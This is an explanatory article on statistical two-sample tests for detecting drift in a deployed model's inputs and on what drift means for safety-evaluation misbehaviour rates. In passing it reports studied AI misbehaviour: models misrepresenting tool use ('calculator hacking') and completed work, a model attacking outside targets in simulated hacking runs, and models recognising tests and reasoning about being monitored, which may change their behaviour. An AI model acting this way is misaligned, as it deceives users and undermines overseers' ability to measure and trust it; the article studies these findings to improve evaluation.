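# Statistical tests for detecting drift in a deployed model's inputs

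## What a drift test compares, and what its answer means

A drift test is a statistical test of whether the inputs now reaching a machine learning model still resemble those on which its behaviour was measured earlier. The tools come from two-sample testing, a branch of classical statistics that tests whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Drift tests matter for AI safety because a safety evaluation measures a model's misbehaviour rate, the share of inputs on which its output counts as a failure, on a particular set of inputs. That rate may not hold for other inputs.

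Suppose a company evaluated its assistant on last spring's conversations and found a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 percent. In the autumn, a hospital network gives the assistant to its nurses, who ask about doses, sedation and drug interactions. The assistant answers fluently and no error message appears. The company's documentation still lists the 0.2 percent rate, but nobody knows whether it holds for the nurses' conversations. Ordinary software often reports an error when it receives the wrong kind of input, but *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". A drift test can provide a warning by comparing a reference sample (here the spring conversations, on which the evaluation's result should hold) with a deployment window (say, last week's requests).

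Real traffic does drift like this. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They compared batches of prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Random batches scored 0.96 against each other, while batches from different periods averaged 0.54, batches from different user groups 0.61, and batches from different places only 0.05. They then fine-tuned small open models on one batch, tested them on another, and compared their answers with those of models fine-tuned on prompts from the same period or user group as the test batch. Another language model judged the answers on quality, not safety. The mismatched models won 37 percent and lost 44 percent of the comparisons across time, and lost about 87 percent across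 user groups. The loss rate was twice as high across user groups even though MAUVE showed slightly less drift between them than between periods, so the size of a drift is a poor guide to its harm.

### Which changes show up in the inputs

The joint distribution of an input *x* and its correct answer *y*, called the label, factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y). The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

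In input drift, also called covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, the nurses send more questions about doses, but each question has the same right answer as in spring. For a safety evaluation, the model's own behaviour has to stay fixed, meaning that the model misbehaves as often as before when given the same input.

In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1 percent of chest X-rays show the disease. In January the classifier flags 5 percent. An outbreak has raised p(y), the share of patients with pneumonia, but X-rays of pneumonia look the same as they did in August.

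Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which means that the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, after a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug, a nurse might ask the same question that someone asked before the change, but giving the old dose as the answer would now be dangerous.

A test on unlabelled inputs can detect input drift, given enough data. It can usually detect label shift too, because more pneumonia means more X-rays that look like pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues showed that, under the label shift assumption, the distribution of a classifier's predictions changes if and only if the distribution of true labels does. Their result also requires that every label in the new data occurred in training and that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each label for each true one) is invertible. A test on the inputs alone cannot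 distinguish the two kinds of shift, since both change p(x).

Concept shift alone does not change the inputs, so no statistic computed only from the inputs can detect it. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans by changing the outcomes but not the applicants' features. All four label-free monitors moved by exactly zero in every window. Concept shift becomes detectable only when the inputs change too, a combination that *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls mixture drift. Such combinations are fairly common, and Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, point out that the categories overlap. If the new dosing guideline prompts many questions about the guideline, a test may well detect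 the change in questions, but it cannot show that the old answers are wrong.

An input drift test also misses changes the company makes to the system. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy among the parts of a deployed system that can drift. If the company swaps in a new model and users carry on as before, the inputs still match the reference sample, but the old evaluation no longer applies.

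### A population, not a single request

Drift is a property of a population of inputs. One request in Old Norse among ten thousand ordinary ones is an outlier, and it gives almost no evidence of whether the traffic as a whole has changed. Drift without outliers is easier to miss. The share of nurses' questions may rise from 1 percent to 15 while each question is ordinary and similar to others in the spring sample, so a filter that inspects requests one at a time will not flag any of them.

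Rabanser and colleagues note that when there is only one new example to judge, the problem becomes anomaly detection, which has its own methods. Their drift tests cannot decide whether any particular input is unusual. Some systems run both kinds of check. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a design for decision models built on language models, scores each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in a reference pool. It separately tests the stream of decisions, in one case by comparing the predicted labels in a 50-item window with their usual frequencies.

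### The vocabulary of a two-sample test

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the reference sample and the deployment window come from the same distribution. It reduces both samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be large when the samples differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that a statistic this large would be rare if nothing had changed, not that there is a 1 percent chance that nothing has changed.

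The operator picks a threshold, often 0.05 by convention, and the test raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. In a valid test, the threshold caps the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when there is no drift. A company that tests once a week at 0.05 should expect up to two or three false alarms a year. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is drift, and it has a definite value only for a specified kind and amount of drift and a specified number of inputs.

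### A permutation test by hand

Calculating the p-value requires knowing how the statistic behaves without drift. A permutation test estimates this from the data by shuffling which sample each point belongs to. For example, the points might be the word counts of four requests from the reference sample (12, 15, 18 and 21) and four from the deployment window (19, 24, 27 and 30).

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the data. Here it is the difference between the two means, ignoring the sign. The means are 16.5 and 25, so the observed value is 8.5.
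2. Pool the eight numbers and discard the record of which came from where.
3. Split the pool into two groups of four in every possible way. There are (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 ways. (Ronald Fisher's famous tea-tasting experiment, with eight cups of which four had the milk in first, has the same 70.)
4. Compute the statistic for each split.
5. Count the splits that reach 8.5 or more. The observed split does. So does the one that trades the 19 for the 21, which gives 9.5. Each has a mirror image with the two groups exchanged, so the count is four.
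6. Divide: 4/70 is about 0.057.

At a threshold of 0.05, the test raises no alarm, even though the window's requests are on average 50% longer than the reference sample's. If the shortest request in the window had been 22 words instead of 19, the two samples would not have overlapped, only two splits would have reached the observed value, and the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029. With four numbers in each sample and no ties, this test can raise an alarm only when the samples do not overlap.

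If both samples come from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "window" carry no information, and all 70 assignments are equally likely given the pooled numbers. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) states that the observed statistic is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the 70, apart from ties, so the chance of a p-value at or below the threshold is never more than the threshold. In the example, that chance is 2/70, or about 2.9 percent, which is below the nominal 5 percent. This reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on the statistic being a difference of means, so the same procedure can be used for much more elaborate tests.

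Listing every split soon becomes hopeless. Two samples of a hundred have roughly 9 × 10⁵⁸ of them. In practice the computer draws some number M of random reshufflings, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reshufflings with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + M).

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that this version is also valid. The added 1 counts the observed arrangement, which is one of the possible arrangements, and keeps the p-value above zero. With 999 reshufflings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

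The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that without drift, every ordering of the pooled data is equally probable. Xie argues that this is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier responses and each conversation builds on its own history. For example, if one nurse pastes the same template two hundred times in a week, those requests all fall in the same window, but shuffling spreads them over both groups. The shuffled statistics are then too small, and the test reports drift too often. Keeping each user's or conversation's messages together when shuffling fixes this problem, but it doesn't account for slower dependence such as a weekly cycle.

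### What the absence of an alarm is worth

A result of "no drift detected" does not show that the traffic is unchanged. A conventional p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but not for it, as Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. A test with 80 percent power misses the drift it was designed to detect one time in five, and an operator can make a "no drift" result likely by collecting very little data.

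Tests can have little power to detect drifts that matter. If nurses send 1 percent of the requests, a window of 50 contains no request from a nurse about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and no test can detect the drift in such a window. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often tests detected drift in image data, averaging over alterations that ranged from faint noise to large distortions. When they altered every image in the new sample, their best method raised an alarm in 64 percent of trials with 100 images. When they altered one image in ten, the rate fell to 25 percent with 100 images and was still only 66 percent with 10,000.

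To claim that inputs have stayed the same, an operator needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. The operator sets a margin in advance, assumes that the true difference is larger than that margin, and claims equivalence only if the data rule the assumption out. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" from a large replication project in cancer biology. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because the original and the repeat were both non-significant. With a generous margin, 4 passed an equivalence test. For drift, the hard part is choosing the margin, which should be based on how much a given amount of drift could change the misbehaviour rate.

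Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Test statistics for a fixed difference grow roughly with the square root of the sample size, so with enough data almost any difference, however trivial, becomes significant. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) found this problem with sales-forecasting models at IBM, as described in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a single variable in two samples. The last two rows below come from their paper, and the first two follow from the same formula.

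| Inputs in each sample | Smallest KS gap that triggers an alarm at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 332,000 | 0.0033 |
| 13,500,000 | 0.0005 |

A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the amount of data, so an operator who wants to know the size has to look at the test statistic. In the study, one day's forecasts differed from those of the training period by a KS statistic of 0.065, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The same difference would have been barely significant with 1,000 inputs in each sample, and not significant with 100. Every KS test in the study was highly significant, yet the forecasts stayed as accurate as before. However, the data covered only a few weeks, during which accuracy never changed, so the study can't show whether a larger difference would have signaled a real problem.

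### The order of the work

Setting up a drift test takes five choices, and each limits the ones after it. The first is the reference sample. An alarm only means that the inputs differ from this sample, so it means nothing if the sample is badly chosen. The second is the representation, the numbers that stand in for each request. Request length was enough in the example above, but nurses and schoolchildren may write requests of the same length, and no later test can detect a change that the representation discards. The third and fourth are the test and its schedule. The schedule matters because a threshold that is right for one comparison is too loose for a thousand. The fifth is the response, which the company should settle before the first alarm. Xie's options include recalibration, human review and suspending a feature, and someone needs the authority to order them based on a statistic,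 before it is clear whether the drift does any harm.

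## Fixing the reference: which inputs a safety evaluation speaks for

A misbehaviour rate is an average over inputs, so it means little until someone specifies the inputs. The company in the earlier example measured a rate of 0.2 percent on last spring's conversations. The same assistant might misbehave a third of the time on a list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and never on a thousand greetings, and all three rates would be correct. A drift test can only indicate that one of these rates may no longer apply, and the choice of reference sample determines which one.

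### From a change in inputs to a change in the rate

Let h(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves on input x. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may go well nine times and badly the tenth. If inputs arrive with distribution p(x) at the time of the evaluation, the misbehaviour rate is

R_P = ∫ h(x) p(x) dx,

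which weights each input's chance of failure by how often that input arrives. Later the inputs follow q(x), and the rate is R_Q = ∫ h(x) q(x) dx. Subtracting one from the other gives

R_Q − R_P = ∫ h(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx.

The subtraction works only if h is the same function at both times, so the system itself must not have changed.

The rate changes only when traffic shifts between inputs with different chances of failure. If nurses' questions replace requests for recipes and the model fails equally often on both, the integral is zero, even if the drift is obvious. A drift test estimates the size of q − p but provides no information about h, so turning a distance into a limit on the rate requires an assumption about h.

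Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study a family of distances that makes the assumption explicit. Pick a class F of functions, and find the function in F whose average differs most between the two distributions:

D_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |∫ f(x) p(x) dx − ∫ f(x) q(x) dx|.

If h belongs to F, its average cannot differ by more than this amount. Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) all have this form, each with its own F, and each bounds the misbehaviour rate.

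### What each bound assumes

Total variation requires only that h lie between 0 and 1, which is true of any probability. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs, as in *A Class of Dimension-free Metrics for the Convergence of Empirical Measures* (2021), and it runs from 0 to 1. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues use a convention that doubles it.) The bound is

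|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Suppose the evaluation found a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the total variation is 0.02. The new rate could then be as high as 0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201, or about 2 percent, which is 201 times the measured rate. This would happen if 2 percent of the traffic moved from inputs on which the model never fails to inputs on which it always fails. A tighter bound requires further assumptions about h.

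Total variation is also hard to estimate in practice. Two finite samples of conversations rarely share any points, so the obvious estimate is close to its maximum even when both samples come from the same distribution. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that this estimator is not consistent and give lower bounds that an analyst can estimate. A lower bound can prove that two distributions differ, but the analyst needs an upper bound on total variation to cap the misbehaviour rate.

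The second bound assumes that h changes gradually. If |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for some constant L, called the Lipschitz constant, then

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L · W(P, Q),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an input a distance d changes its chance of failure by at most L · d, and averaging over all the moves gives the bound.

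Small edits can change a language model's behaviour a great deal, which makes L large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulated hacking exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the model. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 after an edit that ruled out internet access more explicitly. Suppose an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) places the two versions 0.05 apart. L is then at least (0.120 − 0.004) / 0.05, or about 2.3, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 would allow the attack rate to rise by 4.6 percentage points. The true L could be much larger, since it depends on the worst pair among all possible inputs.

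The third bound uses MMD, which compares distributions through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Each kernel generates a space of functions with a norm ‖h‖ that grows as h becomes more jagged. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) defines MMD as the largest difference in averages over functions in that space with norm at most 1. Dividing h by its norm brings it into that set, so

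|R_Q − R_P| ≤ ‖h‖ · MMD(P, Q).

The bound fails if h lies outside the space. With the popular Gaussian kernel, every function in the space is smooth, so if a model switches abruptly from refusing to complying, h has no finite norm and the bound gives no information.

| Distance | Assumption about h | Largest change in the rate | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Lies between 0 and 1 | TV | Samples give only lower bounds on TV |
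| Wasserstein | Changes by at most L per unit of distance | L × W | L is unknown and may be huge |
| MMD | Lies in the kernel's function space | ‖h‖ × MMD | ‖h‖ is unknown and may be infinite |

In practice the last two distances are computed from a representation such as an embedding, so both bounds also assume that requests with the same embedding have the same chance of failure.

Research on domain adaptation, which studies classifiers that meet new kinds of data, faces similar obstacles. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) restates a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, under which the error on new data is at most the sum of the error on old data, the total variation, and a term for any change in the correct answers. That last term is concept shift, which no test on inputs can measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups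 of such bounds. Sixteen, including all that use the Wasserstein distance or MMD, contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. In *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017), for example, this term is the combined error of the best possible classifier on old and new data, which depends on the correct labels for the new data. The term disappears for one fixed model, but L and ‖h‖ remain unknown.

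So the bounds are mostly useful as a warning. An operator can't use a small distance to certify that the misbehaviour rate is still low without also knowing a good deal about where the model fails.

### Rare inputs can carry most of the risk

Drift often arrives as a small addition to otherwise unchanged traffic. Let ε be the contamination fraction, the share of the deployment window that comes from a new kind of input with distribution N. Then Q = (1 − ε)P + εN, and

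Q − P = ε(N − P).

For any function f, the difference between its averages under Q and P is therefore ε times the difference between its averages under N and P. Taking the largest difference over a class of functions leaves the factor ε in place, so

D_F(P, Q) = ε · D_F(P, N).

Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and MMD all shrink in proportion to ε. Many tests use the square of MMD, which shrinks in proportion to ε². The change in the misbehaviour rate also shrinks in proportion to ε, but it adds to a rate that may already be tiny.

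Suppose the measured failure rate is again 1 in 10,000, and a new kind of request makes up 0.1 percent of the window. If the model fails on half of these requests, the overall failure rate rises to about 6 in 10,000. The new requests then account for five-sixths of all failures, even though the window's total variation distance from the reference is at most 0.001.

A general-purpose test will almost certainly miss this. Even if one number separated the new requests perfectly from the old ones, the KS statistic would be only 0.001. By the formula behind the earlier table of KS gaps, a gap that small becomes significant at the 0.05 level only with about 3.7 million inputs in each sample. A simple counter for this kind of request would do far better, since six in a window of 6,000 and none in a reference sample of the same size give a p-value of about 0.03. But someone has to think of the category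 in advance.

### Replaying real traffic through a new model

How much input drift moves misbehaviour rates in practice is an empirical question, and a study that OpenAI published in June 2026 gives the most direct evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release:

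1. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and discarded the rest.
2. The unreleased model wrote the next reply.
3. A grader model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tools.
4. After the release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

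In the notation above, step 3 estimates ∫ h(x) p(x) dx, where h is for the new model and p is the distribution of the old model's traffic. Step 4 estimates ∫ h(x) q(x) dx.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the deployed "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The hospital in the earlier example would probably connect through an enterprise account or its own software, so its nurses' conversations would not appear in these data.

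Forecasts agreed fairly well with later rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. They did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The team improved its method and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but froze them before looking at the outcomes.

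The worst forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. Any difference between those replies and the real ones had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that worked differently, while any difference between GPT-5.4's replies to old and new messages in the same environment had to come from the change in inputs.

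Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This estimates the effect of input drift between two releases, with the model held fixed, and is far below the factor of 201 in the total variation example.

This is encouraging, but it covers only two neighbouring releases of one product, with much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. An entirely new group of users could also have a larger effect.

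Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in service. In the median category, they varied more within a deployment than between one deployment and the next. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI changed its system prompts during the deployments, so the variation within them can't all be attributed to input drift. The team had sampled from a long period to cover seasonal patterns, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

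### Why stress prompts make a poor reference

Many safety evaluations use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they are hard. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues give both rates for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
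|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The failure rate on the hard prompts was about 1,200 times higher than in real use for graphic violence and about 60 times higher for sexual content. The two categories also rank in the opposite order, so no single conversion factor could turn one set of rates into the other. Among categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the hard prompts gave the correct direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, and replayed traffic did in 12 of 13.

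Artificial test items differ from real traffic even more visibly. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label whole conversations as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of items from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of replayed ones. Its reasoning mostly mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

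Total variation is the largest difference in probability over any set, so by these figures it is at least 0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935. A two-sample test based on this detector would usually need only five conversations of each kind to detect the difference. If the detector labelled all five test items as tests and none of the five real conversations, the permutation p-value would be 2/252, or 0.008. An operator who used such items as a reference sample would get an alarm every day, whether or not the traffic had drifted.

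Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others would grade or monitor it in 62 percent of conversations from one group of alignment evaluations and 76 percent from another, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. Its failure rate on the tests may therefore poorly predict how it behaves on similar requests from real users.

Replaying real conversations doesn't always solve this problem. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 0.76 percent of the original traffic, which came from several models. Even replayed traffic may therefore give a distorted misbehaviour rate for agents that use many tools.

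Evaluators still need stress prompts to test for rare and severe failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. To find out whether a model will help with a bioweapon, an evaluator has to prompt it with such a request, because a random sample of ordinary traffic may not contain one.

### Public conversations as a substitute

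Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

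*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, adds o3 and GPT-5, for five models in total, so its figures differ. Ninety-five percent of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too coarse to show whether a rate has doubled.

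Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. These categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that ratio, since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11. The forecasts were weaker there because WildChat contains few agentic tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

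Auditors also cannot see the model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge misalignment. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only modestly, from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion post. The error grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Public data are also of limited use for drift testing, because comparing today's traffic with WildChat would mainly detect how chatbot use has changed since 2024. An auditor can use WildChat to roughly estimate a misbehaviour rate, but needs a sample of the system's own traffic to monitor drift.

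### Choosing the sample

The usable reference is the sample of real traffic on which someone measured the misbehaviour rate. The company should store the inputs with the graded outputs, the dates and the exact version of the system.

Any filter on the reference sample has to apply to the deployment window too. If the reference leaves out conversations with attachments and the window includes them, the test will flag the attachments as drift. Filtering both samples fixes this, but the misbehaviour rate on conversations with attachments remains unknown, and the company should say so wherever it publishes the rate. OpenAI states a similar limit for its replay of internal coding tasks, which it describes as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

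Evaluators sometimes include extra risky inputs to see more failures. This is fine if they record how much they oversampled each kind of input and correct for it with weights, both in the misbehaviour rate and in the drift test. Without weights, the test will detect a difference that the evaluators created.

Measuring a low failure rate takes a large sample. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure with a rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 inputs. Seeing it once isn't enough to estimate its rate accurately. Even a failure with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 could appear anywhere from about 5 to 16 times in a sample of that size by chance. The drift test can run on a smaller random subset, so the cost of grading determines the size of the full sample.

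### When to renew it

As noted earlier, a change to the system voids the measured rate even without input drift. If the failure probability changes from h to h′ while the inputs move from p to q, the total change in the rate is

∫ h(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx + ∫ [h′(x) − h(x)] q(x) dx.

The first integral is the effect of input drift. The second is the effect of the new system, and it can have any size the probabilities allow.

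Replacing a model can substantially change the rate of serious misbehaviour, even when the inputs stay the same. OpenAI gave 54,218 coding tasks to both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Changing a model's instructions can also have a large effect. In simulated office work designed to tempt models into mistakes, Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8 percent of cases, but only 8.0 percent when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The same policy made little difference for Astra, whose rate went from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, so a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on the next. Adding a tool can make new failures possible, such as calculator hacking, which requires a browser tool.

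It is legitimate to count the system prompt and the list of tools as part of the model's input, so that a change in either is input drift. But after such a change, every request in the window would differ from every request in the reference sample, and the test would reject at once without showing whether the misbehaviour rate had risen.

After a change, the company can replay the stored reference inputs through the new system and grade the replies, as in OpenAI's study. This gives a rate before release, but a provisional one, because in a long conversation the input includes the old model's earlier replies, and the new model's replies would have led to a different conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, so the problem may be small for ordinary chat. Once the new system has been in use for a few weeks,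 the company should replace the old reference with a graded sample of the new system's traffic.

A company that changes its grader should regrade the old reference outputs with the new one. Otherwise, it may mistake a stricter grader for a worse model. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. It changed its simulation method so much after making its forecasts that it could not fairly check them against what happened later.

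Even when nothing in the system changes, the reference sample becomes less representative of current traffic over time. The variation within OpenAI's deployments suggests renewing it every few weeks or months, and sooner if an alarm turns out to reflect a lasting change in traffic. If the reference period is very short, seasonal changes can trigger alarms. For example, a sample from the summer holidays will probably set one off when students return.

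Whatever the schedule, each renewal should include a new measurement of the misbehaviour rate. An automated process that only compares each week with the week before can miss slow drift. If the total variation between one week and the next is 0.002, a KS test needs more than 900,000 inputs in each sample to detect it, even in the best case. After ten such weeks, the total variation between the traffic and the inputs that the company evaluated may reach 0.02, which is enough for the misbehaviour rate to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 percent.

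## Representing the inputs and testing one number at a time

A representation is a function φ that turns each input x into one number or a list of numbers called coordinates. The test compares the values of φ(x) in the reference sample with those in the deployment window.

Lipton and colleagues note that for any fixed φ, identical distributions of inputs give identical distributions of φ(x). A change in the distribution of φ(x) is therefore evidence of a change in the inputs. However, the inputs can drift without changing that distribution if the drift affects only what φ discards. Rabanser and colleagues call such cases trivial to construct. They speculate that these drifts are very rare when nobody is trying to evade the test, and they do not offer their methods as a defence against deliberate evasion.

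The function that turns requests into numbers also has to stay the same. If a supplier updates the embedding model, the same request gets different numbers than before. The operator then has to recompute the reference sample with the new version, or the test will report the update as drift.

### What each representation discards

Raw features need no model. For text, they might include the length of a request, its language, and whether it contains certain words. They discard word order, and testing them one at a time also ignores how they combine. Suppose 10 percent of the spring requests mention a child, 10 percent mention a sedative, and the two are independent, so 1 percent mention both. In the autumn, each word still appears in 10 percent of requests, but they always appear together. Requests that mention both, such as questions about sedating children, have become ten times as common,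 although the frequency of each word is unchanged.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found a similar weakness in synthetic data streams where the relation between the features and a label changed but the distribution of the features did not. They tested the features and the label together. KS tests on separate columns missed the change in two of the five families of streams, while KS tests on random mixtures of the columns detected it in all five. A mixture would also help in the sedative example. If each feature is 1 when its word appears and 0 otherwise, the two features add up to 2 in 10 percent of autumn requests but only 1 percent of spring ones.

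Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and keeps the first few. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32, which covered about 80 percent of the variance in one of their image collections. But a new kind of input may differ from the old ones in a direction that barely varied before. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the first principal component is the first feature. If only that component is kept and the second feature rises by 3, or thirty standard deviations, the retained number stays the same.

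Random projections replace the fitted directions with random ones, which take less computation. In the usual sparse version, only about one weight in √D is non-zero for an input with D coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has D = 3,072, so each projection uses about 55 of the image's values, and 32 projections together leave more than half of the values unused. A drift that affects only the unused values has no effect on the test.

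An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, so small details tend to disappear. Suppose the nurses send photographs of medicine labels. The decimal point in "5.0 mg" fills only a few pixels, and an autoencoder that drops it gives nearly the same numbers for "5.0 mg" and "50 mg". A drift test on those numbers could then miss a switch from one dose to the other.

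Text embeddings give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, produces 768 coordinates in its base version and accepts at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). If users start pasting in long reports and putting their question at the end, the embedding reflects only the report, so changes in the questions don't affect it. Operators also discard information when they prepare the text. For example, Seegmiller and Preum used only the first message of each conversation, so changes in later messages could not affect their drift scores.

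MAUVE groups embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs. An operator can do the same and treat the cluster as a category. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the operator can read the requests in a cluster that has grown. But drift within a cluster, such as a move from questions about children's doses to questions about lethal ones, may leave the counts unchanged.

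### Classifier outputs as a representation

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced, uses the outputs of an existing classifier as the representation. The name refers to the fact that the method needs only the classifier's outputs and not its internal workings. Under label shift, the classifier errs at the same rates as before, so the frequency of each prediction ŷ is

q(ŷ) = Σ over y of p(ŷ|y) · q(y).

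Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of X-rays with pneumonia and 1 percent of those without. If it flags 5 percent of the X-rays in January, the share s with pneumonia satisfies 0.9s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.05, so s is about 4.5 percent. The equation has one solution because the two rates differ. If the rates were equal, the classifier's confusion matrix would have no inverse, and the share of X-rays flagged would give no information about s.

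In an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, Lipton and colleagues removed some fives from the training and reference sets but not from the new sample. They ran a KS test on the outputs of a small neural network. Without a shift, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. When half the fives were missing, the test had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves, and further training of the network increased its power.

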